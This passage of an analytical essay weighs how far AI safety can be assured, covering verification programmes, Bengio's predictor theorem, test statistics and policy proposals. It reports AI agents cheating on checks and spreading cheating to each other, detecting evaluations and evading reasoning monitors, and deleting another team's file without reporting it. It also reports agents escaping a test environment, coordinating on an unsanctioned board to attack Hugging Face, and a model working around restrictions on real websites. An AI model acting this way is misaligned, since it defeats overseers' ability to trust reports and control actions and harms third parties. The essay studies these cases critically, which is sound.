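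The British government's research agency ARIA has changed its plans in response to these developments. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. She has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general verification tools, because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in 2027.

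This is a sensible retreat to the area where specifications are clearest. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the money pays for tools that help people examine those specs and assumptions.

### An honest predictor without goals

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee about how training turns out, rather than a proof about the finished program. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that answers questions about the world and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

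The system would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed collection of data. Before training, another program would label the data so that "a blogger wrote that the bridge is safe" counts as a fact about the blogger, while "the bridge is safe" remains a hypothesis. The system should learn to explain what people write without adopting their beliefs or aims.

Training also never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. A published forecast that a bank will fail can start a panic that makes it fail, so a system rewarded when its forecasts came true would have an incentive to publish such forecasts. The Scientist AI trains only on data from before it was put to use, so starting a panic brings it no reward. Before releasing an answer, a separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm,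 and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The remaining danger is that training happens to produce a predictor that underestimates harm, so that the guardrail lets harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. They group all possible predictors into bands according to how badly they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction in any band. Their theorem is that, at every stage of training,

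probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, and the overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The safety guarantee therefore depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They think C is small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. For R, they imagine a predictor screening a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

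Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the fraction could be much larger. A predictor that underestimates how much flattery harms vulnerable people will misjudge every flattering reply to every user. If 1% of the predictors in some band had this bias, and it was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 1% and the bound would be useless for any C of 100 or more. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but couldn't by themselves certify that it is small.

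They also acknowledge the theorem's limits. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, interactions between several predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures harm by what is probable given the available data, which may differ from what actually happens. It assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency. Much of the argument depends on the labelling step, which exists only as a list of requirements.

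People still have to define harm, though they can do it in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for several interpretations. Bengio and colleagues call the question of what counts as harm very difficult and don't try to settle it. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI agent that uses the predictor to decide what to do. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and controls on the rest of the system, which would need their own assurances.

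## How much assurance is enough if certainty is out of reach?

Engineers can prove things about small networks, wrappers and software with a clear specification. For most of what a large AI system does, they rely on tests and monitoring, which leave some chance of failure. Yampolskiy thinks that when humanity's survival is at stake, no such chance is acceptable and "there is no such thing as partial safety".

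Humanity either survives or doesn't, but the probability of survival comes in degrees. If AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the total risk is about 39%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% lowers the total to about 5%, which is still not safe but is plainly better. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves over eight million people in expectation.

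The way risks accumulate supports Yampolskiy's position better. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%, and under any constant annual risk, however small, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. But the risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%. So a small risk that people are reducing may be tolerable even when a smaller but growing risk is not.

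Yampolskiy also grants that losing control of an AI wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, only that people were no longer in charge. The yearly risk of extinction is the chance of losing control that year multiplied by the chance that the loss causes extinction, and nobody has good evidence for the second number.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and the failures are independent. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is large enough to push this below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and testers can reject that value of p "at 95% confidence". The borderline is

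(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p comes out at about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can say that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. They still can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses, though there may be far fewer, or none. To support a rate of one in a billion, they would need three billion tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

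The same rule applies to yearly risks, with years of operation in place of tests:

| Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years | Clean years needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 300 million |

Engineers can assess a reactor's safety without waiting 30,000 years. They can observe many copies at once, or break an accident into parts and test each part. If a core overheats only when three separate pumps fail, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million, provided they fail independently. A few hundred tests of each pump are enough to support that figure. But if a flood disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, the true figure is about one in 1,000, and testing the pumps separately will not reveal it.

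### Why the figures may mislead about AI

AI agents that work together don't fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, that tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Cheating meant passing an automated check without doing the task. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

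The rule of three counts only independent tests. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents in 40 groups of 250, and the agents in each group tend to behave alike. In the extreme case, where each group behaves as a single unit, a record with no failures amounts to 40 tests instead of 10,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7% instead of 0.03%.

An average failure rate is also a reliable guide only if nobody is looking for the failures. The security start-up Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get models to break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. In the November 2026 round, only 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

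Test conditions can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure what a model could do, as long as readers don't treat the results as a forecast of what the public version will do.

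The most awkward difference between testing and deployment is that a model may be able to tell them apart. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in a November lecture that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 when it takes the task to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will take only 100 out of 10,000 to be real, and the chance that it passes all of them is about 90%. The testers will probably see a clean record and conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, although the rate in use is 10 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will show how it behaves when it takes a task to be real.

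There is evidence that this happens, at least in part. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures looked safer on benchmarks because they refused harmful requests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, for OpenAI's newest models. The card recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated, and in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

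No theorem implies that a model can tell a test from real use. Testers can replay tasks recorded from real use, or check a random sample of what the model does after release, so that it has fewer clues about when it is being evaluated. These methods work for ordinary tasks, which come in large numbers, but not for a situation that has never occurred, such as a system's first real chance to take control of a power grid. Testers can only simulate that situation, and the simulation has to be better when the system is more capable.

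### What went wrong in 2026

In 2026, researchers recorded failures ranging from miscounted coffee mugs to a break-in at another company. For each failure, we can ask whether a theorem made it unavoidable.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on each of four tries.

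If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that a model tends to fail on the same few families repeatedly. Asking it the same question twice is therefore a weaker check than it seems. These rates don't carry over to everyday use, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The errors also have nothing to do with undecidability. Nearly three-quarters of them involved visual perception, and counting mugs in a picture is a finite task that people can do at a glance.

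Gray Swan's cheating figures are harder to dismiss because they concern agents that act. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column assumes that an agent's runs are independent.

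| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply equally to all five models, so they can't explain why one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. The two Gemini models even come from the same company. The difference must come from how developers built and trained the models, which is encouraging because developers can change that. But even the best model would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 such tasks. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, so we can't tell from its cheating rate alone how much of its good behaviour would continue outside a test.

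A cheating rate also depends on the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

That same month, in the most serious incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. InternetUA says the agents were looking for the answers to the evaluation, but METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how it was scored.

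Großmann quotes METR's finding that agents recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Vaid later measured this pattern in experiments.

The isolation in this case had gaps, and training had not taught the agents to stop at a limit they could see. Both failures can be explained without a theorem, but that is only partly reassuring. OpenAI had every reason to get the isolation right and still left gaps, and an open gap is just as dangerous when engineers could have closed it.

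In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is again an engineering problem, and the remedy is a limit like the one the greenhouse wrapper imposes. However, a test without a live connection is less like real use and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

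Testing sometimes works. In the autumn, OpenAI scrapped a model, reportedly GPT-6.1 Astra, after it behaved deceptively in tests, so it never became a problem for the public. A single deceptive run can be enough reason to reject a model, but developers can't rule out deception however many honest runs they observe.

The theorems rule out a perfect general checker that would have caught all these failures in advance. Großmann cites a newer proof by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and others that one can build language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Like Rice's theorem, this proof shows only that bad cases exist, and each of these failures has a simpler explanation.

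### Whether to build it at all

People who agree about most of this evidence still draw different conclusions from it. Yampolskiy would build only systems that fall short of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wants the law to require this limit. In *Superintelligent AI*, the group says that no method exists to contain or control superintelligence, that it could arrive before 2030, and that governments should prevent anyone, anywhere, from building it. Over 125 British lawmakers support the campaign. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

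The argument for a ban requires only that nobody has a reliable method of control now and that a failure might be irreversible, so it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorems. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Enforcement is the ban's weak point, because it has to hold everywhere and indefinitely. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence in secret, the chance over 50 years is 39%, by the same arithmetic as before. Competition makes this worse. Christiano describes the attitude among AI companies as "if I don't do this, someone else will". He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. According to Fortune (2026),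 Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do so alone, since competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. One company or country therefore can't solve the problem by stopping alone. This is a reason for an agreement between them, provided each can check that the others are keeping it.

A ban also needs a definition that inspectors can apply. Today's models make breakthroughs in mathematics but still miscount coffee mugs, so there may be no single day when a system starts to outperform people in practically every field.

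Christiano's own proposal avoids some of this. He would slow down immediately by not training bigger and smarter models until the industry has built the means to slow down later. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, and that "our brakes" may already be too weak for that. A pause is easier to agree to than a permanent ban, but rivals can break it as easily as they could break a ban.

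### Managing the risk as it appears

Haider accepts the impossibility arguments and reaches the opposite practical conclusion to ControlAI's. Haider argues that since complete control is unattainable, people should stop pursuing it, accept a small error rate (as Alfonseca and colleagues suggested), and use the money and computing power to detect and correct deviations. That means monitoring systems while they run, keeping people involved in decisions, and using formal verification where it helps.

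People manage most technologies this way, and, as with the thermostat, it works when mistakes show up early and can be undone. Yampolskiy objects that people will "only get one chance" at the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself. People can adapt after an error only if somebody survives it and notices it. An agent that deletes a colleague's file without reporting it, or denies having cheated, withholds the information that an adaptive approach depends on. Haider could reply that people will get plenty of practice on weaker systems first. The incidents of 2026 were practice of this sort, but lessons from weak systems may not carry over to a system that is better at hiding its mistakes. Haider also gives no figure for a "manageable" level of risk, so it is hard to say when people following an adaptive approach should stop.

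Großmann, writing in November 2026, objects to the idea of solving alignment "once and for all", whether developers hope to do so before release or campaigners demand it before development resumes. Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. One failure can spread if a system copies itself, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment. Großmann therefore treats safety as continuous work. Developers and institutions should watch how AI affects society after release, keep reassessing which uses to restrict, and hold whoever deploys an agent accountable for it.

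This covers harms that no test of a single model would find. For instance, public offices have always relied on the time it takes to submit hundreds of comments or applications. AI agents can make this so easy that an office can't cope, even if every submission is acceptable in itself. Großmann wants developers and the affected offices to respond together when that happens.

Continuous work has no defined point of failure, so a company could release a dangerous system, monitor it diligently, and claim to be following the advice. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but doesn't say how a regulator should identify the ones that do. He objects to the suggestion that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes and can leave lesser harms to institutions. He says this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society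 can combine in ways nobody foresaw. That is a good argument for close monitoring, and also an argument for caution before release, since monitoring may detect such changes too late.

### Russell's limit

Russell would require developers to show, before they release a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a set threshold. The New World reports that he compares this with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear. He also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

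In testimony of 2 December 2025, which became public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said the range people would accept as reasonable for extinction risk is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange. His standard is the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million chance each year of losing all of them amounts to an expected 80 deaths a year.

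Experts' estimates of the actual risk are far above Russell's limit. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's view that the chance over the next ten years exceeds 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. But the researcher is guessing what will happen, while Russell is proposing how much risk people should tolerate. Russell says he doesn't know what the widely quoted estimates are based on, beyond the best judgement of the people who made them.

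Other industries already work with numerical limits. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), American reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. That is a hundred times looser than the figure in Russell's comparison. If the world's roughly 400 reactors all only just met the American rule, a core would be damaged about once every 25 years. Anyone setting a limit for AI would likewise have to specify whether it applies to each system or to all of them together. If a thousand companies each met Russell's limit exactly, the combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 100,000.

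The main objection to Russell's proposal is that no developer could show that a system meets it. By the rule of three, this would take 300 million years without an extinction, and nobody can observe extinction repeatedly. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by testing parts and combining the results, but they know what the parts are and how an accident would unfold. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) complains that the AI debate hasn't taken even the first step of a risk analysis, because "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Russell agrees that the risk is very difficult to measure, partly because nobody understands how these systems work.

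He would say that this is the developers' problem, and that they shouldn't release a system if they can't show it is safe enough. He also doesn't think it is sensible to make these systems more capable at present. His position is consistent, but for the most capable systems it amounts to a ban until the science improves, and it has the same enforcement problems. It also gives companies a strong incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk by multiplying guesses together as if they were independent, as in the pump example.

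A more workable version would follow the reactor rule, which limits core damage as well as deaths. Core damage usually kills nobody, but it is a step towards an accident that could, and inspectors can recognise it when it happens. A regulator could set limits for comparable steps in AI, such as agents leaving a test environment or communicating where they shouldn't. METR could count the agents that did this in July. Nobody yet knows how to convert such a count into a probability of extinction, so the limit would still be a judgement about how much risk to take.
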